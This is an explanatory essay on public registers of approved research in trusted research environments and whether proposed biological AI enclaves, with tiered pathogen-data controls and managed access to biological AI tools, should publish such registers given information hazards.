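# Public registers of approved research projects and information hazards in biological AI enclaves

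## Secure research environments and their public registers

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing environment in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data that they cannot take out. Researchers log in remotely, run their analyses on the operator's machines and receive only results that someone has checked. Health researchers use TREs to study patient records, and many of the organisations that hold such records keep a public register of the projects they have approved, which names the organisation behind each project and describes its purpose in plain language.

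Biosecurity researchers now propose similar environments for pathogen data and the AI models trained on it. These biological AI enclaves would hold material that their operators judge too dangerous to release openly. A health register lets patients see who is using their records and why. A register of the same design for an enclave would show any reader which laboratories study which dangerous traits of which pathogens, and this might help someone who wants to cause harm. Enclave designers therefore have to decide whether to keep a public register and, if so, what to include in it.

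### One project through a health TRE

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know whether people who grew up in polluted air have more asthma as adults. Long-running studies that have followed volunteers since childhood have the data, but nobody could post those volunteers' medical histories online. A trusted research environment (TRE) lets her use the data anyway. The steps here combine the practices of several operators, which differ in the details.

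She first applies, giving her name, employer, research question and the datasets she needs. At UK LLC, the UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration, whose TRE holds data from studies of this kind, each application receives its own number, and staff provide only the data that the question requires. If the operator approves the project, she and her university sign a data access agreement, a contract that limits them to the approved purpose. Some TREs also make her take a course in disclosure control, where she learns how a harmless-looking statistic can identify a person.

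Then she writes her analysis. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the central idea of the TRE model, which is that approved users bring their code to the data and the records stay where they are. Her code runs on an isolated virtual machine that accepts no connections from the internet, and she can install only software that the operator allows. The records contain codes instead of names. When she has produced a table of asthma rates by level of pollution, an output checker from outside her team looks for anything that could identify a volunteer, such as a cell that describes only two people in a small town. The table can leave the TRE only after it passes this check.

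Operators usually organise these controls under the Five Safes, a framework for assessing data access. *Safe People* covers the epidemiologist's identity, training and contract, and *Safe Projects* covers the approval of her research question. *Safe Data* covers the choice of datasets and the removal of names, *Safe Settings* covers the locked-down machine, and *Safe Outputs* covers the check on her table.

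The public sees the project through its register entry. Each UK LLC entry lists the application number, project title, lead applicant's name, organisation, approval date and application status. Clicking the number opens a lay summary and the list of datasets. UK LLC fills in a final field, for results and impact, when these are known, so it may stay empty for a long time.

### The 2022 standard for registers

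British data holders have a common standard for these entries, *Improving transparency in the use of health data for research*, which the UK Health Data Research Alliance published in January 2022. The Alliance brings together public bodies, hospital trusts, biobanks, medical charities and other organisations that hold health data. The standard defines a data use register, the health sector's usual name for a public register, as a public record of the data that an organisation has let approved people and organisations access securely for research, innovation or service evaluation. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, defines it more briefly as a clear record of how people's data are being used, by whom and for what purpose.

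The data controller, the organisation that decides what happens to the data, is responsible for the register, even where another body runs access on its behalf. The standard covers at least all research by outside organisations, and the Alliance encourages custodians to list internal uses too. A project that uses data from several custodians should appear in each custodian's register.

Every entry should contain at least seven fields, which the Alliance sorts by the Five Safes.

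| Field | Heading | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Lead applicant organisation | Safe People | The legal entity that signs the access contract |
| Project title | Safe Projects | The title of the study or request |
| Lay summary | Safe Projects | The problem, aims and expected outcomes, in language the general public can follow |
| Public benefit statement | Safe Projects | The effect on the public that the applicant expects |
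| Latest approval date | Safe Projects | The last date on which a custodian approved the request |
| Dataset names | Safe Data | The datasets the project uses |
| Access type | Safe Settings | Whether the researchers work inside a TRE or receive a copy of the data |

None of the seven fields falls under Safe Outputs, and none names a person. The full specification, a list of about thirty fields for custodians with the resources to go further, fills both gaps. It includes the names of the principal investigator and everyone else with permission to use the data, their persistent researcher identifiers, the funders, a technical summary for specialists, any plan to link datasets, and links to the results and code. UK LLC already exceeds the minimum by including a lead applicant field. For applications it has declined, it publishes only the number, the organisation and the status.

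The Alliance also recommends that custodians fill their registers "in near real time", straight from the access application. The minimum is therefore limited to seven fields that an applicant would supply anyway, so a custodian has no reason to wait for further paperwork before publishing. During the transition to this way of working, registers should run no more than three months behind approvals. An entry that meets either limit will normally appear long before the project has produced a result, so a register mostly records what people intend to find out. For pathogen research, this is an earlier and different kind of disclosure from a published paper.

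Custodians should publish the register both as a searchable web page, because patients and the public are the main audience, and as a machine-readable file in a format such as CSV or JSON. Researchers and funders asked for the file so that they could combine registers and analyse them in bulk, but anyone else can do the same, including people the custodians did not have in mind. The Alliance expects the file to hold more detail than the web page in some cases. Custodians without their own system can host a register on the Health Data Research Gateway, a public website run by HDR UK.

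An ordinary register entry can do little harm. London SDE's *Data Use Register* lists the projects that the London Secure Data Environment has approved since December 2025 ("secure data environment" is the National Health Service's name for a TRE). One project, led by Imperial College, received ethical approval in June 2026. It concerns testing for lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood that raises the risk of heart disease. The team uses North West London data on patients with diseased arteries to study prevalence, patient characteristics, care, costs and outcomes. The project is expected to help more patients get the test and to provide better evidence for future British guidance on heart disease. The register gives all of this in one sentence, and about the worst anyone could do with it is find out what a rival group at Imperial is working on.

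### The exception clause

Respondents to the consultation on the standard gave two main reasons why publication in the register might lag behind approval. One was missing paperwork, which the short list of fields should fix. The other was a need to protect the privacy of the research team, "and/or nature of the project". In the second case, the Alliance accepts that a custodian may have legitimate grounds to delay an entry or keep it private, but says this "should be the exception, not the rule".

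When custodians use the exception, the Alliance encourages them to disclose the number and type of organisations whose entries they hold back. It also says that lay representatives should, as far as possible, review decisions to delay, "to test for reasonableness".

These safeguards are fairly loose. Under the first, a custodian need only disclose how many organisations have unpublished projects, not how many projects there are. The second covers lay review of decisions to delay publication, but the Alliance does not say whether lay representatives should also review decisions to keep an entry private permanently. It also does not set a maximum delay or define what makes a case legitimate. Its only example is a request agreed under a non-disclosure agreement, which suggests that it was thinking mainly of commercial confidentiality. A lay panel can judge whether a drug company's wish for discretion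 is reasonable, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the title of a virology project is dangerous, and the standard offers no guidance on this.

Still, the phrase "nature of the project" is broad enough to cover a security concern, so a custodian could hold back a hazardous entry without breaking the standard.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

A health TRE protects the people its data describe, whereas the operator of a biological AI enclave would worry about what an AI model could learn from its data, which might not describe people at all. Bloomfield and colleagues base their case for controls on early evidence that a model's abilities depend on its training data. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training. Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly on tasks about viruses that infect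 humans after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). When some of the same researchers later gave Evo 2 data of the missing kind, its predictions about such viruses improved. Leaving data out of an openly released model therefore achieves little if anyone can find the data elsewhere and add them back.

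The resulting proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much the data could add to dangerous AI capabilities. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data | Access control | Main technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this is the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
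| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, detection of unusual behaviour, limits on download rates, a record of the user's stated intent |
| BDL-2 | Traits, such as host range, of viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals | Identity accreditation | Hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
| BDL-3 | Traits, such as transmissibility and virulence, of viruses from families likely to infect humans | Use approval | A TRE, with real-time risk scoring of each task |
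| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses come to exceed the known natural forms in such traits | Pre-screening | A TRE, with a record of where data came from and facial recognition of users |

The technical measures accumulate from BDL-1 upwards. Managed access means giving a tool or dataset only to vetted users, with stricter checks for riskier items. Bloomfield and colleagues do not define "use approval" or "pre-screening". "Use approval" most naturally means that somebody approves each particular use of the data, as a health TRE approves a project, while "pre-screening" suggests a further check before an applicant reaches that stage.

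At BDL-3 and BDL-4 the enclave would work much like the epidemiologist's TRE, but each step would also aim to prevent biological harm. The data access agreement would prohibit malicious or unduly dangerous aims. Output checkers would look for dangerous biological sequences and usable protocols as well as breaches of privacy. A researcher who trained a model on high-hazard data inside the enclave could not take out its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The enclave would need far more computing power than a health TRE has, and Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules. The rules would cover only newly created data, bind private as well as publicly funded scientists, and give researchers a guaranteed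 timetable and a right of appeal.

The tiers are provisional. They are based on the assumption that a model most needs functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus does rather than just its genetic sequence, to acquire the worst capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several existing models predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. The researchers say they would have to revise the tiers if sequences turned out to be enough.

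Outbreaks raise a more practical difficulty. The proposal lifts restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant ongoing outbreak, but someone has to decide when an outbreak qualifies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who otherwise admires the scheme, examines how this would have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers had chosen their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions in those weeks, before anyone knew the scale of the threat and perhaps before the panel had met. Whoever decides when to release a withheld register entry would face the same difficulty.

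Data controls of some kind have wide support, but support for this particular scheme is less certain. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Pannu (2025), one of the scheme's lead authors, asked Congress in December 2025 to have the White House's science office develop a formal framework for biological data controls. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a policy memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposed a managed access framework for American biological data, including pathogen data.

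### Managed access to the models

The BDL scheme governs what goes into a model. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that also works on biological threats, has published a companion proposal for the finished tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) divides these tools into four risk levels. A tool's level depends on how far someone could misuse its capabilities, and rises if its developers used new experimental data, if it produces designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

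Access depends on both the level and what the user receives. A user with the full model (code, training data and weights) can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never recall it. A user who sends queries through an application programming interface (API) never holds the model, and the developer can monitor its use. Carter and Butchello therefore make API access one step easier at each level above the first.

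| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns one virus used in gene therapy and is unlikely to work for others | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
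| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogens, validated with new experimental data | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

For "identifiable, legitimate users", the developer can simply check an institutional email address and look at the institution's website. Users who need a reason for access must also take a video call or have their government identification checked, and show a link to the scientific community, such as publications. For the full model at level 4, the developer should verify the project by asking for grant documents and evidence that the institution supports or oversees the work, and by contacting a second person there who knows the plans. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid users to share the tool, and Carter and Butchello suggest that developers could host the weights on protected machines from which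 nobody can download them. This would in effect put the model inside a biological AI enclave.

Small academic groups may lack both the staff and the motive for any of this. The same Virginia academic, in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), describes sitting on promotion committees that took years to learn to reward open-source software and mostly would not count a managed release as a contribution. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried more about fairness, since tests of legitimacy tend to favour scientists at rich and well-known institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello respond by keeping the criteria flexible and treating API access as a way to reach more people.

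### What an enclave would know, and who would see it

An enclave that ran both sets of checks would collect nearly everything a health register contains. Its staff need the applicant's organisation and the project plan to verify a level 4 project. They need to know which datasets the project requires before they can approve a use of BDL-3 data. The approval has a date, and the access type is obvious. Only the lay summary and the public benefit statement would have to be newly written, and the enclave could ask for both on the application form, as health TREs do. It could then fill a register in near real time with almost no extra work.

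It would also hold much that the minimum standard leaves out, including the names of individual scientists, whose identities it has checked. From BDL-1 upwards, it would also keep audit logs of who accessed or changed the data, when and how, with cryptographic signatures to guard against tampering. Such a log is similar to a job log, which records each piece of code run against protected data.

Neither proposal contains a rule on how much of this the public should see. Bloomfield and colleagues note, in a passage on secure computing, that some TREs keep a public log of every job run against real data, but they do not say whether a pathogen TRE should do so. In their account, audit logs are for tracing leaks or misuse, checking compliance and following the chain of custody, all of which an operator or regulator could do in private. Their governance chapter gives scientists deadlines and appeals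 but does not mention a register.

The February 2026 *Science* article that introduced the BDL scheme to a wider readership takes its precedents from health research. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, the article cites the American All of Us programme and OpenSAFELY, an English TRE for patient records, to argue that tiered access is feasible and already familiar to scientists. OpenSAFELY publishes its users' code and a log of their jobs, which makes it an awkward model for a discreet enclave.

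Carter and Butchello take no position on registers either. They expect managed access to assure the public that life scientists are working responsibly, and they want platforms to judge users by transparent criteria, but platforms could publish those criteria without listing the people they admit. One interviewee said that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves to a platform for fear that their research interests could make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Those scientists would presumably like a public list even less.

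Both proposals are about whom to let in, so this silence doesn't imply opposition, and a reporting rule could come later. In the meantime, an enclave that adopted the 2022 health standard unchanged could use the standard's exception clause. But it might have to cite "nature of the project" for most of what it approves at BDL-3 and BDL-4, and the Alliance wrote that ground for the occasional confidential project.

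## What public registers are for and whether they achieve it

The purpose of a register determines how much an enclave would lose by keeping most of its entries private. In health research, registers have four main purposes, which their supporters often fail to distinguish. They let custodians account to the people whose records they hold, outsiders look for misuse, applicants check that a custodian treats them like everyone else, and researchers find and build on each other's work. The evidence that registers achieve all four is weaker than the enthusiasm for registers suggests, partly because so many custodians have kept a poor register or none.

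### How well custodians keep registers

Before the UK Health Data Research Alliance wrote its standard, Karrar, Khan and colleagues at HDR UK checked which registers already existed. For *Analysis of Data Use Registers published by health data custodians*, they searched the websites of 53 British custodians in May 2021 and found registers at 28. Forty-six of the 53 belonged to the Alliance, which counts transparency among its founding principles, but the team found registers for only 22 of those members. The team may have missed a few, but a register that researchers can't find when they look for it is not much use to patients.

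About 85% of the 28 registers had a lay summary, but that figure includes many summaries written in technical language. Only 46% referred to the datasets used, 39% named the funders, sponsors or collaborators, and about a third described the expected public benefit. Nineteen custodians did not say how often they updated their registers, and the other nine updated theirs at intervals ranging from a day to three months. Fewer than half of the registers had a search function, and fewer than a third let readers download the whole list.

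The 2022 standard gave custodians three months to compare their practice with it and six months to finish a first round of improvements. *How can we support adoption of the data use register standard?* (Karrar, 2022) reported in April 2022 that the shared register on HDR UK's Gateway held entries from 13 custodians. Progress after that was patchy. *Improving transparency in data access processes* (Macaulay, Bellavia and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 72 Alliance members' websites at the end of 2022, which found that many still had no list of approved projects and about 80% did not offer a downloadable application form or explain in detail how they assessed applications.

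In August 2023, HDR UK and its partners responded with a broader set of Transparency Standards. The standards contain 28 recommended actions, several of which go further than a register of approvals. Under the standards, custodians should publish a summary of each approved study within three months, the main decisions of their access committees, their reasons for refusing applications, and a short summary of their audit findings. HDR UK then offered grants of up to £15,000 to organisations that would put some of the recommendations into practice. Twenty-three applied, and 19 received a total of about £245,000.

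Macaulay and colleagues report that 14 of the 19 organisations worked on the standard that covers registers, mainly by gathering their summaries of approved studies and making them easier to find. Thirteen of those 14 published committee decisions, in some cases including refusals. That is a good result for a small sum and only five months. But the reviewers favoured applicants who had already tried to improve their transparency, most of the organisations were well resourced, and a single round of grants could not show whether anyone would keep the pages up to date after the money ran out. The programme also didn't measure whether public trust in the organisations had increased, which Macaulay and colleagues list as something to assess in future.

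medConfidential (2025), a British campaign for the confidentiality of medical records, was less impressed with the state of the sector. It wants every project in every TRE to appear in a public register, together with all the data available to that project. In March 2025 it rated the main British environments and gave OpenSAFELY the best mark for transparency. Six of the eight regional NHS environments in its table also passed, but five of those six had no more than four projects to list. Thames Valley and Surrey listed none. London had been running longer than the other regions and had tens of projects, and medConfidential alleged that it had agreed with its commercial customers to limit what it published about them.

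The table comes from an advocacy group and gives one-line verdicts without explaining its method. Still, its criticism of London is specific and concerns the region with the most to disclose about business customers. London has since published the register described in the previous section, with entries from December 2025.

### Whether registers earn trust

Custodians have good reason to worry about trust. *Involvement in data initiatives* (Jones, 2023) reports that more than a million people opted out of NHS data sharing in one month in the summer of 2021. They were reacting to a plan to give researchers and companies access to anonymised records from family doctors, which the government then put on hold. The Alliance opened its consultation on registers in July 2021, and its main argument for them was that openness would help custodians show that they deserved trust.

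In the UK Health Data Research Alliance's consultation, only 60 people completed the online survey, of whom 93% were "very" or "somewhat" supportive of all five of the Alliance's recommendations. Focus groups with patient and public panels added another 54 responses. The Alliance counts 75 members of the public among everyone who took part. If all the focus group responses came from members of the public, then only about 21 of the 60 survey respondents were members of the public, and the rest were researchers, custodians and other professionals.

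Whatever their exact mix, the respondents cared enough about data governance to answer a consultation on it. Few of them objected to a register, which matters when custodians have to do the work. The survey doesn't show what share of the public wants a register, and it did not test whether seeing one changes anybody's mind.

Most people have probably never seen a public register of research projects. Lagerstedt, of the group Understanding Patient Data, reports a representative online survey of 1,000 people across the UK in which 54% knew "nothing" or "a little" about how the health service uses patient data. The Health Foundation's *NHS must protect and build public’s trust* puts the share who know very little or nothing at 61%. A register can hardly reassure people who do not know that researchers use their records. If it affects public trust at all, it probably does so through the few people,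 such as journalists, campaigners and patient representatives, who read it and tell others.

When members of the public do learn how the system works, they ask for more openness. In the spring of 2021, 54 people, broadly representative of England's population, sat on three online citizens' juries about health data schemes the government had introduced during the pandemic. Each jury met for eight days, heard expert witnesses and voted. Laverty, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The power and promise of transparency*, watched the small-group discussions and took notes. The jurors largely supported the schemes but wanted to know which organisations were involved, what each one did and what would happen to the data after the pandemic. One juror said of the secrecy, "The only reason for not publishing is that they are hiding something."

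This is better evidence than the consultation, because the organisers recruited a cross-section of the public and gave them time to think. It shows what informed people ask for, but not whether they would trust a custodian more once they got it. Deliberation is also a confounding factor. According to Understanding Patient Data, NHS England research found that taking part in deliberation about patient data itself makes most people more confident about how the data is used. Visitors to a register read only a paragraph, without the 36 hours of presentations and argument that jurors get.

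The nearest thing to an experimental test comes from the United States. In *Consumer Views on Privacy Protections and Sharing of Personal Digital Health Information* (2023), Gupta, Iyengar and colleagues showed 3,539 adults short scenarios in which an organisation reused people's data in connection with diabetes. The scenarios varied in who used the data, where it came from, what it was used for and which of four privacy protections applied. Each participant rated nine of the 192 combinations on a five-point scale of willingness to share. This method, conjoint analysis, lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to the overall rating.

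| Change in the scenario | Effect on willingness to share (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|
| People gave permission for the use | +0.32 |
| People could have their data deleted | +0.16 |
| Experts checked that privacy would be protected | +0.13 |
| People could view the data collected from them | +0.08 |
| A technology company used the data, instead of a university hospital | −0.17 |
| The purpose was marketing a drug, instead of research | −0.40 |

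Gupta and colleagues found that the fourth protection, "data transparency", had the smallest effect of the four. It meant being able to view one's own data, whereas a register shows what other people do with it. Participants cared a lot about how others used their data. A switch from research to marketing lowered their willingness by more than any single protection raised it. Two of the facts that affected their willingness, the user and the purpose, are the core of a register entry. A register could therefore lower trust as easily as raise it, depending on what the custodian has approved.

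These were also ratings of imaginary cases. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor the British researchers tested the effect of a real register by showing it to some people and not to others, then comparing how far each group trusted the custodian. One experiment gives some reason to expect a small effect. *Consumer Views on Health Applications of Consumer Digital Data and Health Privacy*, an interview study of American adults, cites work by Obar and colleagues in which people signed up to a simulated social network. The participants found its long privacy policies a nuisance, and the additional information did not necessarily leave them better informed.

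The philosopher Onora O'Neill has a more basic objection to treating transparency as a route to trust. As Laverty and colleagues summarise her view, trust is valuable only when people place it in those who are trustworthy. Trustworthy custodians are honest, competent and reliable, and publishing a list does not make a custodian any of these. A careless custodian could keep a flawless register, and patients reassured by it would be worse off because they would be trusting someone who did not deserve it.

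Defenders of registers can argue that a fall in trust can count as a success. A register shows what the custodian has approved, for whom and why, which gives people evidence for deciding whether to trust the custodian. A patient who reads the register, dislikes what she finds and opts out has used it as she should. The custodian may also choose more carefully if it expects strangers to read its decisions.

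Research reviewed by Laverty and colleagues suggests, however, that the prospect of exposure can lead organisations to conceal more. Disclosure can also leave individuals to interpret a mass of complicated information without the power to act on what they find. The defence of registers therefore depends on readers who can recognise a bad project and do something about it. If such readers exist, there should already be examples of problems they have caught.

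### What registers have helped to expose

UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data from half a million volunteers, provides three recent test cases. It already had a public list of approved research when Karrar and colleagues did their search in 2021.

In November 2023 an Observer investigation by Das, *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms*, reported that UK Biobank had given insurance consultancies and technology firms access to its database several times between 2020 and 2023, despite a pledge that it would not. The firms wanted to build tools to help insurers predict a person's risk of chronic disease. UK Biobank objected mainly to the article's account of the pledge. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, called the article "extremely misleading" about what volunteers had been told, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank denies sharing health data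 without volunteers’ knowledge*. Camrose (2023) said for the government, in the written parliamentary answer *UK Biobank*, that volunteers had received an assurance about identifiable data and that this assurance still applied.

It is unclear whether Das started from UK Biobank's public list. The list could have helped, since it records approved projects and UK Biobank had approved these. In January 2025, after consulting its participant and ethics advisers, UK Biobank stopped approving applications from insurance companies. Supporters of registers hope for this sort of correction, although nothing shows that the register caused it.

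The second dispute arose in 2024, when the Guardian reported that a far-right network had gained access to UK Biobank data. UK Biobank replied that it had never approved any of the people named, that a search of the internet and the dark web had found nothing of concern, and that a transcript in the article mentioned a type of file it does not use. Whoever is right, the register could not have exposed such a network, because it has no entries for people without approval. At most, a reader could have used it to check whether UK Biobank had approved the people named, and then only if the entries named individual researchers.

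The most recent case involved clear evidence of wrongdoing. A report on the work of UK Biobank's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026) describes advertisements on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, that offered access to UK Biobank data. UK Biobank appears to have learned of them from an anonymous email. It traced one advertisement to an approved project at a Chinese hospital, where a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported data and offered them for sale. UK Biobank believes nobody bought any. Anyone who had looked up the project beforehand would have seen a legitimate hospital study.

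The dispute over care.data, an NHS data scheme that the government abandoned after a backlash in 2014, is not an example either. Laverty and colleagues attribute the scheme's collapse to poor communication and public unease about how the data might be used, so the dispute was mainly about a policy, not a project that somebody found on a register.

A register records what a custodian has approved, so it can help outsiders find approvals that the custodian should not have given, as in the insurance case. It cannot help them find an approved researcher who breaks the rules or an intruder who never applied. The best documented problem that outsiders have found was in a register itself, when medConfidential noticed how little London was publishing.

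This record is weak, but it should not count too heavily against registers. Journalists often do not disclose how they found a story, and if the prospect of publicity deters a company from applying, nobody will write about it. The registers of 2021 were also a poor tool for detection because most did not list who was paying for the research, which an outsider who suspected a hidden commercial motive would check first.

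### Fairness to applicants and help for researchers

To judge whether a custodian has treated her fairly, an applicant needs to see its refusals as well as its approvals. If she is turned down and has only a list of approvals, she can point to a similar project that was approved, but she cannot tell how many others were refused, or why. The Transparency Standards therefore ask custodians to publish refusals and the reasons for them, leaving out names where appropriate, and to share decisions that set a precedent. Macaulay and colleagues expect this to make decisions more consistent, but they do not report any measurement of whether it has.

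Clear rules may do more for fairness than any public register. UK Biobank says that it used to treat applicants from insurance companies like other commercial or academic researchers. This was even-handed, but it led to a scandal. A published rule now excludes all applicants from insurance companies, and they can find this out before applying. When HDR UK's Public Advisory Board surveyed Alliance members in 2021, only 11 of the 22 that replied published decision criteria that a lay reader could follow. Applicants in London were also treated unequally if medConfidential was right that commercial applicants there could negotiate how much of their work was made public.

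A register could plausibly help researchers see that another team has already begun the study they are planning, and help funders see which datasets nobody uses. Most respondents to the Alliance's consultation saw value in timely information about current projects, and 98% supported adding links to results. But Karrar and colleagues found such links in only 29% of the existing registers they examined. In 2025 medConfidential found it "curious" that environments advertised their datasets on HDR UK's Gateway but did not use it to list the resulting projects or papers.

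Early entries also disadvantage researchers by revealing their work to rivals. In their work on the standards, neither the Alliance nor HDR UK has published a count of studies dropped as duplicates or collaborations that began with a register entry, so for now the claim that registers reduce duplication and encourage collaboration is based on common sense.

### What remains without patients

Most of the data in a biological AI enclave would not describe a person, and this affects each purpose differently.

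Fairness to applicants is still a reason for an enclave to keep a public register, and may be a stronger reason than it is elsewhere. An enclave would judge whether a scientist is legitimate as well as whether her project is sound, and Carter and Butchello's interviewees already worry that such judgements will favour rich and famous institutions. Outsiders could check for this if the enclave published how many applications it had accepted and refused, from what kinds of institution and from which countries, with its reasons. They could detect a broad bias without knowing what each project was about, but an applicant who wanted to compare her case with a similar one would need more detail.

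Researchers would also still gain from knowing about each other's work. This field might benefit further, because a team has less reason to repeat a hazardous experiment if it knows someone has already done it. A catalogue open only to approved users would provide most of these benefits, though scientists outside the enclave, including those deciding whether to apply, would miss out. Coordination is therefore a good reason to keep a register but a weaker reason to make it public.

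Detection is harder to assess. An enclave can approve bad projects just as a health custodian can, and the consequences could be much worse, but fewer people would be able to recognise a bad approval. A journalist needs no scientific training to wonder why an insurer appears in a list of medical projects, but a reader would have to know a good deal of virology to see that a proposed model of viral host range is reckless or that its safety plan is inadequate. Many of the people who know enough will be applicants to the same enclave and have reasons to stay on good terms with it. The enclave's register would not reveal theft or borrowed logins, just as UK Biobank's did not, and catching them is a job for security staff and auditors.

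The original purpose of public registers, to account to the people whose records researchers use, seems no longer to apply. Whether the public is still owed an account depends on why patients were owed one.

### Two arguments for owing the public an account

The first argument for public registers rests on consent. A volunteer gives her records to a custodian on certain conditions, for example that only approved researchers will use them, and only for health research. She can usually withdraw, and to decide whether to do so she needs to know what the custodian does with her records, so the custodian owes her that information. A public register is the cheapest way to give it to many thousands of volunteers.

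This argument does not apply when the data are about a virus. A measurement of how a protein binds to a cell does not describe a person who could opt out, or who shared it on condition that it be put to good use. Some pathogen samples do come from patients, and their records may include an age, a place or a date of illness. The enclave would mainly owe those patients protection of their privacy, and would not owe them a list of every project that used a laboratory measurement made years later.

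Even in health research, however, consent is not the only reason for openness. The citizens' juries of 2021 discussed schemes that relied on emergency rules, under which the government had set aside the usual duty of confidentiality. Nobody had asked the jurors for permission, and the lack of consultation was one reason they wanted an explanation. They seem to have thought that such an important decision needs to be justified to the people it affects, whether or not they consented.

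A second argument for pathogen registers builds on the same idea but starts from risk. Work on dangerous pathogens can harm people who have no part in it, because a laboratory accident could start an outbreak or someone could steal or misuse a result. The people exposed did not agree to the risk and cannot opt out. Those who impose a serious risk on others without asking owe them at least an explanation of what they are doing, why it is worth the danger and who has checked that it is safe. That explanation is hard to give without describing the work. Because an outbreak would not stop at a border, they owe it to almost everyone, and only a public document can reach that many people.

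The argument seems to apply to enclaves too. An operator puts data behind BDL-3 or BDL-4 controls because the data could help a model acquire dangerous capabilities. It cannot easily tell the public that the data are too dangerous to release but that work on them imposes no risk worth explaining. The risk may be smaller and less direct than a laboratory's, since data cannot infect anyone and harm would arise only if somebody later acted on a prediction or a design. The explanation owed to the public could therefore be shorter.

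The most serious objection is that a public explanation might add to the risk it is meant to justify. The duty to explain exists because people have an interest in not being harmed. If a register entry would help someone cause an outbreak, publishing it would damage that interest, and the people owed the explanation would have good reason to object. Residents below a dam are entitled to know that competent engineers have inspected it, but not to have the inspectors publish a map of its weakest points online, and few of them would want that. On this view, the enclave must answer to somebody on the public's behalf but need not disclose every project to everyone.

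The objection is a good one, but it covers only entries that would help an attacker. The duty to explain still applies to the rest. Nor does the objection justify hiding the number of projects, the safety rules or the names of the people who approve applications, unless publishing these would also be hazardous. If the enclave alone judges which entries are too dangerous to publish, it can excuse itself from giving the explanation it owes, and it may withhold projects that are merely embarrassing.

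## What a register entry about pathogen research could reveal

The public has a claim to an explanation except where an entry would help an attacker, so an enclave needs a way to tell which entries would. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied most of the vocabulary people now use for this in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He leaves open how common or serious these hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling a register entry an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it.

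### Five kinds of information hazard

Bostrom lists six ways in which information can pass between people, each with its own hazard. Evocation hazard comes from vivid presentation, which is uncommon in data use registers. The other five can all arise in a register and are easiest to tell apart by what a reader learns. The examples below are about locks.

| Hazard | What the reader learns | Example |
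|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | The details of how to do something harmful | The exact shape of a master key |
| Idea hazard | That something harmful is possible, without the details | A common type of lock has a flaw that nobody had thought of |
| Attention hazard | Which of many known possibilities deserves effort | Of several hundred published flaws, locksmiths are worried about one |
| Template hazard | A way of working that the reader can copy | How a successful gang divides up its jobs |
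| Signalling hazard | Something about whoever supplied the information | A lock company has quietly replaced the locks in its own offices |

An idea can be enough for a reader with the right skills to work out the details. In Bostrom's example, a suitably prepared developer who knew that fission could power a weapon might work out how to build an atomic bomb, and proof that somebody had already built one would make others more likely to succeed.

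Attention hazards are less intuitive because the information may have been public for years. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods and doesn't know which would work best, so pointing to a few promising ones saves him much of the search. Repeating a published fact can therefore add to the risk if the repetition draws attention to it.

Most of Bostrom's discussion of signalling concerns reputation. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because working on it would make them look like crackpots too. In a register, the more important signals are about the reviewers, whose beliefs a reader can learn from the projects they approve.

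### A fictional entry

Suppose an enclave has approved a project in which Dr B of University A will use dataset D to predict T, a trait that makes outbreaks worse, in virus family F. The entry below has the seven minimum fields of the 2022 health standard, plus the lead applicant's name, which UK LLC also publishes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Lead applicant organisation | University A |
| Lead applicant | Dr B |
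| Project title | Predicting trait T in virus family F |
| Lay summary | Some viruses in family F have trait T, which makes outbreaks harder to control. We will train a model to recognise T from laboratory measurements. |
| Public benefit statement | Health agencies could identify dangerous strains sooner. |
| Dataset names | D |
| Access type | Inside the enclave, BDL-3 |
| Latest approval date | 3 March |

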